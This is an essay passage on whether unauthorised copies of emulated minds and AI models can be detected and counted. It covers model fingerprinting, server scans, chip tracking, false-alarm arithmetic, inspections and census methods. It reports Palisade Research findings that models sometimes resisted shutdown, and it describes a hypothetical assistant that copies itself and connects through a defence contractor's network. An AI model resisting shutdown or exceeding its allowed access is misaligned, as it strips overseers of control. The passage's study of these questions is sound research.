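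Attribution also can't distinguish Anna from her copies, because they all write alike. Even a perfect test would show only that Anna's mind had written a letter. To learn that an eleventh copy exists, the investigator has to rule out Anna and her ten authorised copies. Anna could make this easier by having every authorised copy digitally sign her work, so that an unsigned letter in Anna's style would stand out.

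AI models offer a better test of these methods, because researchers can run hundreds of models whose origins they know. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tests a program that tries to identify the model behind a chat service from its answers alone. The program sends the service questions suited to its field, such as medicine or programming. It sends the same questions to 27 candidate models, has them continue the service's answers, and sends follow-up questions. It then ranks the candidates by how closely their responses match the service's. The right model came first 80.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a random guess, and was in the top five 92.1% of the time. These results cover 18 sets of hidden instructions, which can greatly change how a model answers.

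An investigator who has only a finished text can't ask follow-up questions. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes a program that learns how each family of models writes, then calculates which family most probably produced a given text. It was right 74.27% of the time when both the subject and the model version were new to it, nine percentage points better than the best rival method. It also identified the source of every tested model that had been trained on another model's output. If this worked on people, Anna could check whether a suspicious chatbot had been trained on her copies' conversations, which her terms might forbid.

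Thieves can alter what they steal, so it's also useful to test whether one model derives from another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next word. They then do the same with the suspect and several unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the others, they conclude that it derives from it. In tests on more than 600 models, they found 80–90% of the true derivations, and 90–95% of the derivations they reported were real. They warn that heavy retraining could hide the connection, and they mostly assume that the person who altered the model wasn't trying to defeat the test.

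Detection was less successful on a harder set of models in *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The method asks two models to complete short pieces of computer code, swaps a few neighbouring letters in the prompts, and asks again. A model and its descendant should change their answers in similar ways. With false alarms limited to at most 1% of unrelated pairs, the method caught about 40% of derived models. In the paper's comparison, a test that reads the model's internal workings caught about 63%. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that tests based only on answers are less reliable because the answers vary randomly from one attempt to the next.

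How well an alteration hides a copy depends on the type of alteration. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested a way to recognise descendants of one model, Llama-3-8B, from their answers. The method identified 94% of those that other people had trained further and 83% of those they had compressed by storing each number less precisely. It wrongly flagged no unrelated model. These figures are much better than Han and colleagues', but the two tests covered different models, so they don't show which method is better.

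An owner can improve the chance of finding an unauthorised copy by planting a mark in the model before anyone steals it. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) trained a model to answer certain questions in a way that spells out a code, and recovered between 96% and 100% of the code's digits under six different sets of instructions and with the questions reworded. Compressing the model made little difference. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), planted marks also survived compression, and most of the models kept them after further training on two sets of examples.

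A person could plant a mark without anyone editing her brain. Before the scan, Anna could settle on an odd reply to an innocent question, such as what her favourite soup is. If a thief held a copy of her captive and censored her messages, the copy might still be able to send that reply. But the thief can also look for the secret by questioning the copy and resetting her to an earlier state.

All these methods need something the copy has said or made. If an interrogator keeps the copy's answers private, there is nothing to test. A holder who sells the copy's work can have an AI model rewrite it first. A LessWrong commenter suggested personality-removing software to protect digital people, but it would work equally well for their kidnappers.

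### Searching the internet

Researchers have also searched the whole internet for machines running Ollama, a free program that lets people run language models on their own computers. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but some common ways of installing it open it to everyone, and it doesn't ask for a password.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for such machines almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They tried every address in the internet's older numbering system, IPv4, at the port (a numbered entry point) that Ollama uses by default. When a machine replied, they asked which models it had, but never gave a model any work. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, of which 16,059 responded on the last day. More than a quarter appeared on a single day, and half appeared on no more than five. Police who followed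 up a tip a few weeks later would often find nothing at the address. (The machine might still be running elsewhere, since one computer can change its address.)

A separate survey, *Silent Brothers* by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found a similar total of 175,108 machines in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of them were in China. About a third were on large cloud platforms and another third on telephone and home networks. SentinelLABS couldn't identify the network type for 16% or 19% of the machines, depending on the method of classification. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but nobody has the same power over a home computer.

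Both surveys found machines whose operators had left them exposed to the internet, which a thief would not do. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see machines that were behind firewalls or password-protected gateways, had IPv6 addresses, or used a port other than the one scanned. Changing one setting is therefore enough to hide a machine from their survey. They also relied on each machine's own list of its models, so they would have missed a stolen file with an innocuous name.

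The models in these surveys are also tiny compared with a mind. The one Xu and colleagues saw most often is a 271-megabyte file, and the smallest mindstate in Sandberg and Bostrom's range is more than two million times as large. A scan like this might one day catch someone who rents out a stolen mind, because customers need a way to reach it, but it would be much less likely to catch a sadist, who has no customers.

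### Cloud companies and chip makers

A copy who never touches the public internet still needs hardware, which somebody sold or rented to the holder. A few companies could do much of the searching. In Xu and colleagues' survey, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for almost 47% of all daily sightings of exposed machines, and the researchers suggest that such companies search their own networks for these machines and warn the customers. Searching for unauthorised minds would be harder, because a company would need to know who its customers are and what they are running.

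In January 2024, for reasons other than finding copied minds, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A rule like this would discourage people from renting machines under a false name, but it would miss a thief who used his own hardware, a provider in another country or somebody else's account.

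It would also miss him because he isn't training anything. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A copy at the low end of the range uses 10¹⁵ operations a second and would take 317 years to perform that many. A limit on copies would have to cover running a mind, and the authorities would have to recognise when a computer was running one.

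A cloud company can learn something about a customer's work without reading the data. It knows how many chips the customer rents, how long they stay busy, how much they communicate with each other, and how much data goes in and out. An emulation running at normal speed might keep its chips busy day and night while exchanging little data with the outside world, but so might a weather model, a simulation of a new drug or the training of an ordinary AI. Patterns of use could therefore help a company decide which customers to ask for an explanation, but they couldn't prove that anyone was running a mind.

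Chip makers could help to locate the hardware. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a signed message. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting its secret key and answering from somewhere closer. By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional location software for its chips. Such software was meant to catch smuggling, and it wouldn't detect a stolen mind running on a chip that is where it should be.

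These records are far more useful if a copy needs a lot of hardware. The table compares a mind that fits on one chip with one that needs the memory of 2,200 Blackwell Ultra chips, the low end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range. It assumes each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts.

| Trace | If one chip is enough | If a copy needs 2,200 linked chips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | One chip, perhaps second-hand | An order that few buyers could place |
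| Cloud rental | One small rental among millions | A rental large enough for the company to review individually |
| Electricity | 1.4 kilowatts, about as much as a small electric heater | About 3 megawatts, before cooling |
| Place | A spare room | A data centre |

In the right-hand column, a government could ask every owner of a large computer what it is for. A thief could hardly avoid the question by spreading the mind over many small machines, since the slow links between them would make it run far more slowly. He would have a better chance of hiding it in a large data centre. One copy would take up about 2% of a cluster of 100,000 chips, and a dishonest manager might record it as testing.

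This advantage lasts only through the early years of emulation. DataPacRat wonders, in the notes to LoadBear's guide, whether minds will run on thumb drives by 2055. If emulation came to need much less hardware, copies would move from the right-hand column to the left, where sales records are almost useless for finding them.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the authorities could nevertheless test every workload in the world's data centres, and that 100 of the 10 million workloads are unauthorised copies. The test catches 90% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It finds 90 copies but raises 99,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm took an hour to check, fifty inspectors would need about a working year to check them all.

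Innocent workloads outnumber copies by 100,000 to one, so even the test's 1% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would barely help.

The table shows several ways of searching the same 10 million workloads. The second row uses the figures from SetPrint for comparison, although that test compares AI models and can't recognise minds.

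| Search | Copies found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| One test that catches 40% and wrongly flags 1%, as in Han and colleagues' results | 40 | about 100,000 | 0.04% |
| A second 90% test on everything the first one flagged | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| A third 90% test on whatever remains | 73 | about 10 | 88% |
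| One 90% test on only the 10,000 largest workloads, if all 100 copies are among them | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Repeated testing works well here, but it misses 27 of the 100 copies. This result depends on the tests making independent mistakes, which is optimistic. If one test wrongly flags a drug simulation because it resembles a brain, the next test will probably flag it too. A second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as the customer's identity or a message from the copy.

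As the last row shows, a copy is harder to find when it needs less hardware. If a copy needs thousands of chips, inspectors can ignore small workloads and rely on a single test of moderate quality, but if it fits on one chip, they have to search all 10 million chips.

These sums also show why good laboratory results can mislead. Nikolić and colleagues report that 90–95% of their accusations were correct, but that figure depends on how many of the models they tested were derived from one another. If derived models were very rare, most of the same test's accusations would be false. A result of no false alarms, as with the Llama-3-8B models, can also mislead. A test that wrongly accuses 1% of unrelated models has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 300 of them. Showing that the rate was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 unrelated models.

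The example also assumes that the test never flags an authorised mind, but a test that recognises minds would flag all of them, including Anna's ten lawful copies. Investigators would need a register to tell lawful copies from the rest. Because a thief might present his copy as one of the ten, the register would have to record which machine each copy was using, and that information would also help kidnappers.

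### Inspecting private computers

Checking any of these alarms requires looking inside the computer. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Their main reason is that someone with such a computer could create, imprison or kill a mind inside it unnoticed. They add that dangerous AIs may need close surveillance, and that ordinary laws on wages, workplace safety or gambling would also have to apply inside computers if most people lived and worked there.

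The argument is strong if running copies can suffer. Few people think that owning a house entitles someone to keep a prisoner in the cellar, and a computer that can run a copy of a person could be used to hold one captive in a similar way. But police usually need a reason to suspect a particular house before searching it, whereas Bostrom and Shulman's principle covers every machine that can run a copy. With a test like the one above, more than 99.9% of the owners whose machines raised an alarm would have done nothing wrong.

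Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would get full access to the computer, look through everything on it, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. *Rules*, a chapter of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, describes a similar idea. A temporary copy of a police officer examines private data in isolation, and if it finds no violation, it ends without revealing anything else.

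For an honest owner, an inspector that forgets what it reads would be better than a human one. A human officer who reads somebody's letters will remember them, and may gossip about them or take a bribe. A forgetful inspector might find a stolen mind among a company's files without passing on the company's trade secrets.

The owner still has to trust whoever chose the inspector's question. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 33 are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. A government that could change the question at each visit might ask whether the owner had written to a certain journalist, then whether he had criticised the president. The law would have to fix the question in advance and limit how often anyone could ask it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better tools for coordination could make despots more totalitarian and harder to overthrow. A government able to inspect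 every computer would be well placed to find and delete its opponents' minds.

Publishing the code helps only if somebody can understand it. Bostrom and Shulman raise this problem when they discuss "treaty bots", AIs that two rivals build together to enforce an agreement. The arrangement fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. A citizen reading the source code of a government's inspector would usually be the weaker side, although independent experts could examine it for him.

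Having the inspector forget what it reads may not fully protect privacy either. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that an AI able to work out someone's private thoughts might violate that person's privacy merely by thinking. If so, the inspector does some harm before it forgets anything. Inspections meant to protect a copy living in the machine would expose her memories and feelings to a stranger, perhaps every month. She might reasonably prefer a private conversation with the outside body, as Anna's terms provide.

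The inspector would also be vulnerable, because it sees only what the owner's machine shows it, just as a captive copy does. A thief could download the inspector's public code, run it on his own computer, and rewind it after each failed disguise until one worked. To prevent this, the authorities could keep the inspector's exact methods secret, but then the public couldn't check them. A better solution would be to run the inspector on trusted hardware that the authorities brought with them, with direct access to the machine's memory and power supply. That requires a physical visit, which is practical for a few thousand data centres but not for every home.

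If the inspector is a mind, the plan also creates many short-lived copies. Checking 10 million workloads once a month would take 120 million inspections a year, each ending with a mind losing its memories or its existence. If the inspector only had to recognise a running mind, simpler software that isn't a person might be enough. That would avoid the problem, but the software would probably be worse at telling a prisoner from a well-treated employee.

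Encryption is the most serious practical obstacle to finding an unauthorised copy. Bostrom and Shulman note that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. If Christiano's secure home worked as he hopes, no inspector could read the mind inside it or tell a kidnapped copy from one who had chosen to live there. Banning such homes would let inspectors examine the minds, but it would also remove the best defence a copy has against thieves. An inspector could instead send a message into the home asking whether the occupant needs help. But the holder carries the messages, so he might never deliver the question, and he could claim that the occupant had chosen not to answer.

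## Can all the running copies be counted?

Showing that a limit has held is harder than showing that it has failed, because one unauthorised copy is enough to prove a failure. If Anna is limited to ten copies, somebody has to establish that an eleventh doesn't exist anywhere, which takes a census of all running copies, authorised or not.

LoadBear's copies have tried to count themselves. Besides the 2,387 running copies and the 182 that have gone silent, their guide estimates that there are roughly 15,000 stored mindstates. LoadBear warns that "a complete census may be impossible", because anybody could be running him in breach of his terms. The 15,000 is the least reliable of the three figures, because a stored file sends no messages and LoadBear gives no method for the estimate. The other figures could change quickly, since there are about six stored files for every running copy and a holder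 with enough hardware could start any of them at any time.

### Numbers for those who announce themselves

LoadBear worked out a way to number copies long before anyone could make them. LoadBear.1 is the first publicly announced copy started from the original mindstate, and LoadBear.2 is the second. Each further number marks another generation, so LoadBear.2.1 is the first announced copy started from a saved state of LoadBear.2. The saved state is LoadBear.2.0. The guide's author, LoadBear.1.1.3.15, is the fifteenth copy started from the third copy of the first copy of LoadBear.1.

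A name like LoadBear.1.1.3.15 implies a minimum number of announced copies. A fifteenth copy must have fourteen predecessors, so this name implies at least 1 + 1 + 3 + 15 = 20 copies, including LoadBear.1.1.3.15 himself. It doesn't show how many of them are still running.

A copy who never announces himself gets no number, but he can name himself by the date he started, as in LoadBear.2040-04-01, and add the time to the second if he likes. If two holders each start a copy on the same day, the copies can end up with the same name without knowing about each other. The scheme helps tell volunteers apart, but it can't be used to count captives. For example, the copy who worked alone for thirty years of his own time was discovered only through the logs he left behind, so a census taken while he was running would have missed him.

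### One copy or several?

Even with access to every computer in the world, counting the running copies of a mind would require a rule for what counts as one copy. Suppose a company runs one AI model on 1,000 servers, each handling 50 conversations at a time, and stores the histories of a million customers so that they can resume their conversations later. The total could be one, 1,000, 50,000 or a million, depending on whether the rule counts models, servers, active conversations or customers' stored histories.

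| What the census counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Servers with the model loaded | 1,000 |
| Conversations under way | 50,000 |
| Conversations that a customer could resume | 1,000,000 |

Counting servers doesn't give the number of running copies, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), because companies spread a single conversation over several machines and a single chip handles several conversations in parallel. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that Chalmers has recently argued for counting "virtual instances", which can persist from one conversation to the next. If the service switches between different models during a conversation, he would count the thread, meaning the conversation with its memory and context. Whether we count instances or threads, one popular model could be a very large number of beings if they are conscious.

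*This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that an average user who feels able to recognise the AI model Claude by its behaviour may know nothing about servers or threads. Familiarity with its behaviour is enough to recognise a character, but anyone counting copies also has to know whether two encounters were with the same one.

One way around the problem is to count jobs instead of copies. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts a model that is a virtual friend to a hundred people as a hundred minds, because each relationship is separate. He includes any system with enough outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not it is conscious. On this basis, he expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his 95% range covers several orders of magnitude.

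He also tries weighting each system by how much of a mind it appears to be. He scores five traits from 1 to 3 and makes the weight proportional to the square of the total, so a system that scores 10 counts about twice as much as one that scores 7 (100 against 49). These weights may suit a forecast of how much AI will matter to society, but they would be a poor basis for a cap on copies, because a holder could halve his official count by making his copies slightly less capable.

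For emulations, the hardest case is two identical copies that run in step. They start from the same state and receive the same input, so they have the same thoughts at every moment. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one between them. The opposite view is troubling because it implies that a holder could copy a mind in agony a thousand times and do no further harm, provided that the copies were kept in step.

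The best case for the rival view is a thought experiment by Wei Dai in the LessWrong post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. A hundred identical simulations of our world are running in step, and the organisation that maintains them is almost out of money. It can shut down 99 and keep one going until the end of the universe, or it can take a 1% chance of saving all hundred and otherwise lose them all. Both options save one simulation on average, so someone who values every copy equally should be indifferent. Wei Dai prefers to keep one for certain and guesses that most people would too. He concludes that extra identical copies add little value, though he says he can't fit this intuition into a wider theory.

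Commenters on the post disagree about how far to trust the intuition. One notes that it evolved among creatures that could not be copied, and adds that indifference would look more reasonable if somebody else were certain to keep another fifty simulations running. Another goes further than Wei Dai and regards synchronised copies as one individual in two places, who becomes two only when the copies' experiences diverge.

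The count may not be a whole number. Bostrom argues in *Quantity of experience* that when a computer has unreliable parts, or does only some of its work in parallel, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences.

A cap on copies can be set without deciding whether two copies running in step are one mind or two. Together they can do only one copy's work, but it is safer to count them as two because their holder can separate them at any moment by sending one of them a different message. An exception makes sense for a holder who runs one mind on three machines and compares the results to catch errors, as spacecraft engineers do with flight computers. Without it, Anna's ten copies would count as thirty if each were run this way. To qualify, the holder would have to show that the machines can't accept different inputs.

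The number of copies depends on when they are counted and over what period. An office that starts a thousand one-hour copies a day has about 42 running at any moment, on average, and starts 365,000 in a year. The average matters for hardware supply, and the yearly total matters to anyone who thinks ending a copy is a kind of death. If only running copies count, a holder can report none by pausing them all on census day. Anna's terms prevent this by counting paused copies until they go into long-term storage.

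For edited copies, descent is a better test than resemblance, because small edits can make a copy unrecognisable over ten years without any single edit marking the change. Copies might also merge. LoadBear's software library includes MindSwarm, a program that transmits what one copy sees and hears into the brain of another. Two copies linked like this still count as two as long as either could carry on without the link. If their memories and current thoughts have combined inseparably, a register should close both entries and open a new one that names both parents. Otherwise a holder could explain away five missing copies by reporting that they had merged into a sixth.

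### Holding copies responsible without counting them

Lawyers already face a version of this problem. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies might count as one culprit or eighteen, and some of the other models no longer exist.

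The article distinguishes thin identification, which links each action to a responsible human, from thick identification, which sorts the AIs themselves into agents with coherent goals so that a penalty affects whichever agent caused the harm. How many agents to count depends on what the AIs want. Suppose one of two identical twins commits a crime. If each twin cares only about herself, a court has to punish the guilty one. If both are content as long as either succeeds, punishing one deters neither, and the court has to treat them as a single agent.

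There is some evidence that AI models differ in this way. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which models sometimes resisted being shut down, and did so more when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy. This suggests that at least some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, although a model may also be repeating what people have written about death.

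Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles to sorting AIs into agents. AIs work in swarms, and models from different companies cooperate. An agent's parts can change one by one until none of the original remains. Some instances last for only one task, and a copy may inherit all of its parent's memories or none. Finally, nobody can yet read an AI's goals from its weights.

One proposed solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Whoever held its secret key could act for it and issue limited permissions to others. For example, one copy might be allowed to spend up to $100, while another could only view the network settings. A public registry would list the owners and the keys needed to check signatures. A bank could confirm within a fraction of a second that a payment was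 authorised, without knowing how many AIs the company contained or whether it had dealt with the same one the day before.

The company's property gives the AIs inside it a reason to behave as one agent. An AI with the key will share it only with others whose goals it trusts, because a disloyal partner could spend everything. Companies that choose badly run out of money and can't pay for the computers they run on. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to pursue reasonably coherent goals and to respond to fines. They also think the law will eventually have to make registration compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check the AI's credentials beforehand, and some customers would prefer not to check.

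A-corps are a good way to settle who pays. If LoadBear's copies worked through such companies, a creditor could sue the company that borrowed the money, and the other LoadBears would not be liable. The proposal doesn't help enforce a cap on the number of copies, because an A-corp could contain one copy or a million. It also can't protect a copy whose holder never trades with anyone. The law would recognise the company and no separate agent inside it. That may be a convenient fiction for software, but it would leave an emulated person with no claim against the company that ran her. Arbel and colleagues set aside whether AIs are conscious, and accept that consciousness would be a further reason for legal personhood. Emulations would need a register of persons as well as a registry of companies.

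### Offline, encrypted and hidden

A register of running copies would miss any copy that its holder chose to hide. Nobody can remotely count the copies on a machine with no network connection. Somebody has to visit it, and the visit shows only what was running that day.

Encryption can also prevent an accurate count. An inspector can find a building full of computers and read its electricity meter but still not know how many minds are running inside. If the building has the capacity to run a hundred copies at normal speed, the encrypted programs might be one copy at a hundred times that speed, a hundred at normal speed, a thousand at a tenth of it, or software that contains no minds, such as a weather forecasting program.

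Holders also have reasons to give a false number. A thief will report zero, and so may an honest person who is protecting a copy from kidnappers and doesn't trust the register to stay confidential. Penalties for false reports will persuade some of the honest holders to report truthfully, but the copies most in need of help are held by people who are already risking prison.

Other holders will overstate how many copies they are running. If each copy brings in a vote or a stipend, a holder with one copy may claim ten and have it answer under ten names. The census taker can question all ten at once, but a single copy running ten times faster than normal could still keep up. To be sure that the copies are separate, an inspector has to see ten running states on the hardware.

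### How much does Rice's theorem matter?

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that any test could find every copy. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about the behaviour of programs, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

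The proof shows that a perfect test would solve a problem already known to be unsolvable. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program behaves like Anna. For any other program, P, someone could write a new program that first runs P, throws away the result, and then behaves like Anna. The new program behaves like Anna if P eventually finishes, but never gets that far if P runs forever. Running the checker on the new program would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work this out for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

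The theorem has little practical importance for a census, because it concerns everything a program would ever do, whereas a census counts only what is running now. A program that waits a year before starting Anna isn't running her yet, and an inspector can come back in a year and look again. By watching a real machine for a fixed number of steps, the inspector can always find out what it does in those steps, although this may take a lot of computing.

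The theorem also rules out only a test that is right about every program. It allows one that recognises many copies and returns "unknown" for the rest. Inspectors can compare a file's hash with the hash of Anna's mindstate and identify an exact copy at once. This catches only careless holders, since changing a single bit changes the hash. For everything else, the authorities could make owners responsible for getting their software approved. Large data centres might run only software from an approved list, much as many phones install only apps that the manufacturer has signed. Nobody would then have to work out what an unlisted program does, because the data centre would not run it.

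Being a mind may not be the kind of property Rice's theorem covers. If consciousness depends on how a program computes its answers, two programs could give identical answers while only one of them had experiences. This would be a harder problem for a census than the one Rice's theorem raises, and no amount of computing could solve it without a theory of consciousness.

### Estimating the copies nobody has found

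Ecologists often need to count animals they can't see. To count fish, for example, they catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time.

The same method works for copies. Suppose one sweep of the world's computers finds 200 unauthorised copies and a second, independent sweep finds 150, of which 30 were also in the first. The second sweep suggests that the first had found 30 out of every 150 copies, or 20%. If 200 copies are 20% of the total, the total is 1,000. In general, the estimate is the first catch times the second, divided by the overlap:

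200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

Together, the two sweeps found 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different copies, so the estimate implies that another 680 exist. With an overlap of only 30, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, and a standard formula gives a 95% range of about 700 to 1,260 for the total.

If another 400 copies are on offline machines that neither sweep could reach, the true total is 1,400. The estimate stays at 1,000, because the sweeps still find 200 and 150 copies, with 30 found by both. It would be the same with 4 million unreachable copies. The 95% range doesn't change either, because it accounts for chance variation in the sampling, not for copies that could never be sampled.

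The table shows this problem alongside two others. In the third row, 400 of the 1,000 copies are easy to find and 600 are hard to find, so both sweeps tend to catch the same ones. In the fourth row, half of the copies stop running between the sweeps and new ones replace them.

| Situation | True number at any moment | Expected overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies equally easy to find | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
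| Another 400 that no sweep can reach | 1,400 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Some much easier to find than others | 1,000 | 50 | 600 |
| Half replaced between sweeps | 1,000 | 15 | 2,000 |

All of these would affect a real search. Many of the addresses in Xu and colleagues' survey appeared only briefly, so two sweeps a month apart would have overlapped little. Sweeping twice in one week would help. But if police rescue everyone they find in the first sweep, none of them can turn up in the second, so an estimate would need two teams searching separately at the same time.

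Identical copies are also hard to count because a copy that has moved to another machine looks the same as a new one. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to leave a mark in the copy's saved state or ask the copy to remember a number, but a holder who restored the copy to an earlier state would erase both.

A third sweep using a different method, such as checking electricity records, could show whether some copies are easier to find than others, and statisticians can correct for that. But no correction can account for copies that every method misses. Official counts of people have the same limit. The US Census Bureau uses a second survey to estimate how many people its main count missed, but that survey doesn't cover prisons, nursing homes or remote parts of Alaska.

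### A ceiling from the world's hardware

A hidden copy still needs a computer, so the world's total computing capacity limits how many can run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The table shows how many emulations 15 million H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could run at normal speed if they did nothing else.

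| What one copy needs | Most copies that could run at once |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations per second, ignoring memory | 15 million |
| The same, with 625 terabytes in fast memory | about 1,900 |
| LoadBear's mindstate, 100 petabytes in fast memory | 12 |
| 10³⁰ operations per second | none |

The ceiling is somewhere between zero and 15 million, a range too wide to be much use until somebody knows what an emulation requires. It is out of date, because manufacturers have delivered many chips since January and a valid ceiling must include all of them. It also leaves out the billions of ordinary processors in phones, laptops and games consoles.

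A more basic weakness is that computing capacity restricts how much thinking copies can do, not how many copies there are. A chip that can run one copy at normal speed can also run a thousand at a thousandth of that speed, if their holder keeps most of the data on cheap disks and loads each copy in turn. Together, those copies would live through only one year of experience per calendar year. A cap on total experience is suitable for limiting suffering or work, but slow copies could still outvote everyone else.

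The upper limit is even looser for AI models, because one chip can handle many conversations. Shiller thinks computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds and expects demand to matter more.

Inspectors could lower the ceiling by finding out what the chips are doing. If they confirmed that 14.9 million of the 15 million were busy with other work, 100,000 would be left. At 625 terabytes per copy, those could hold at most twelve copies in fast memory, and a ceiling that low would be useful to Anna. If a copy needed only one chip, the ceiling would be 100,000, which would be of almost no use to her.

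### Why a mindstate can't be tracked like plutonium

The closest real attempt at such a census is the inspection of nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check that each declaration is correct (the declared material is where the country says it is) and complete (the country has no other material). Checking completeness proved much harder. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to ones they had regularly visited. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

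Inspectors use bookkeeping to check that a declaration is correct. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, roughly the amount the agency considers enough for one bomb. Reactors create plutonium and use up uranium, but engineers can calculate the amounts from the reactor's records.

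Even plutonium accounts are imperfect. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If its measurements are off by 1%, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could disappear within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and surprise visits.

Even a perfect count of a laboratory's mindstates wouldn't reveal a theft. Suppose the laboratory starts the year with ten copies of Anna, receives none, ships none and ends the year with ten. Its accounts would balance even if a thief had taken a million copies in June. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortage, but a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. Without a shortage to look for, inspectors lose the main way of checking whether a declaration is complete.

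However, some things that a copy needs cannot themselves be copied. A hidden chip is missing from where it should be, so inspectors could compare chip makers' sales records with the chips they can find, at least for large orders. Liu and colleagues' quantum tokens would work better, because the number of tokens would limit the number of running minds. But anyone can make new tokens, so the authorities would have to control which ones a mind accepted when it first started. Tokens also would not stop a thief from running an unprotected mindstate.

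Inspectors also look for traces that a secret programme can't easily avoid leaving. They wipe surfaces with cloth and test the dust for particles of enriched uranium, which can expose undeclared work. A computer running a copy gives off only heat, as all computers do, so the heat wouldn't show inspectors that a copy was running.

### Using an incomplete count

An incomplete count can still prove that somebody has broken a limit. If inspectors find eleven separate copies of Anna running at once, the cap of ten has been broken, however many others they missed. Finding only ten would not prove that her holders had complied. In the example with two sweeps, a court could rely on the 320 copies that inspectors had seen, but a defendant could reasonably dispute the other 680.

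Proving compliance requires an upper limit on how many copies could be running. If the suitable hardware not used by the ten known copies is too little to run an eleventh, the cap has held, at least for copies at normal speed. This could work in the early years of emulation, when one copy fills a data centre, but once a copy fits on a single chip, there will always be enough spare hardware for another.

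A government may care less about the exact number of unauthorised copies than about whether it is rising. Repeated counts can show this if each finds the same share of the copies. Suppose a yearly sweep finds 320 copies and the next finds 480. The total may have grown by half, or the inspectors may have become better at finding copies. To check, they could hide 50 harmless test programs that use hardware in the same way as a copy before each sweep. If they find 20 in the first year and 30 in the second, their detection rate has risen from 40% to 60%. The estimated total is then 800 in both years (320 ÷ 0.4 and 480 ÷ 0.6), so the increase in the count comes entirely from better searching. However, the test programs must be hidden as well as a thief would hide a copy, and inspectors can learn how thieves do this only from those they have caught.
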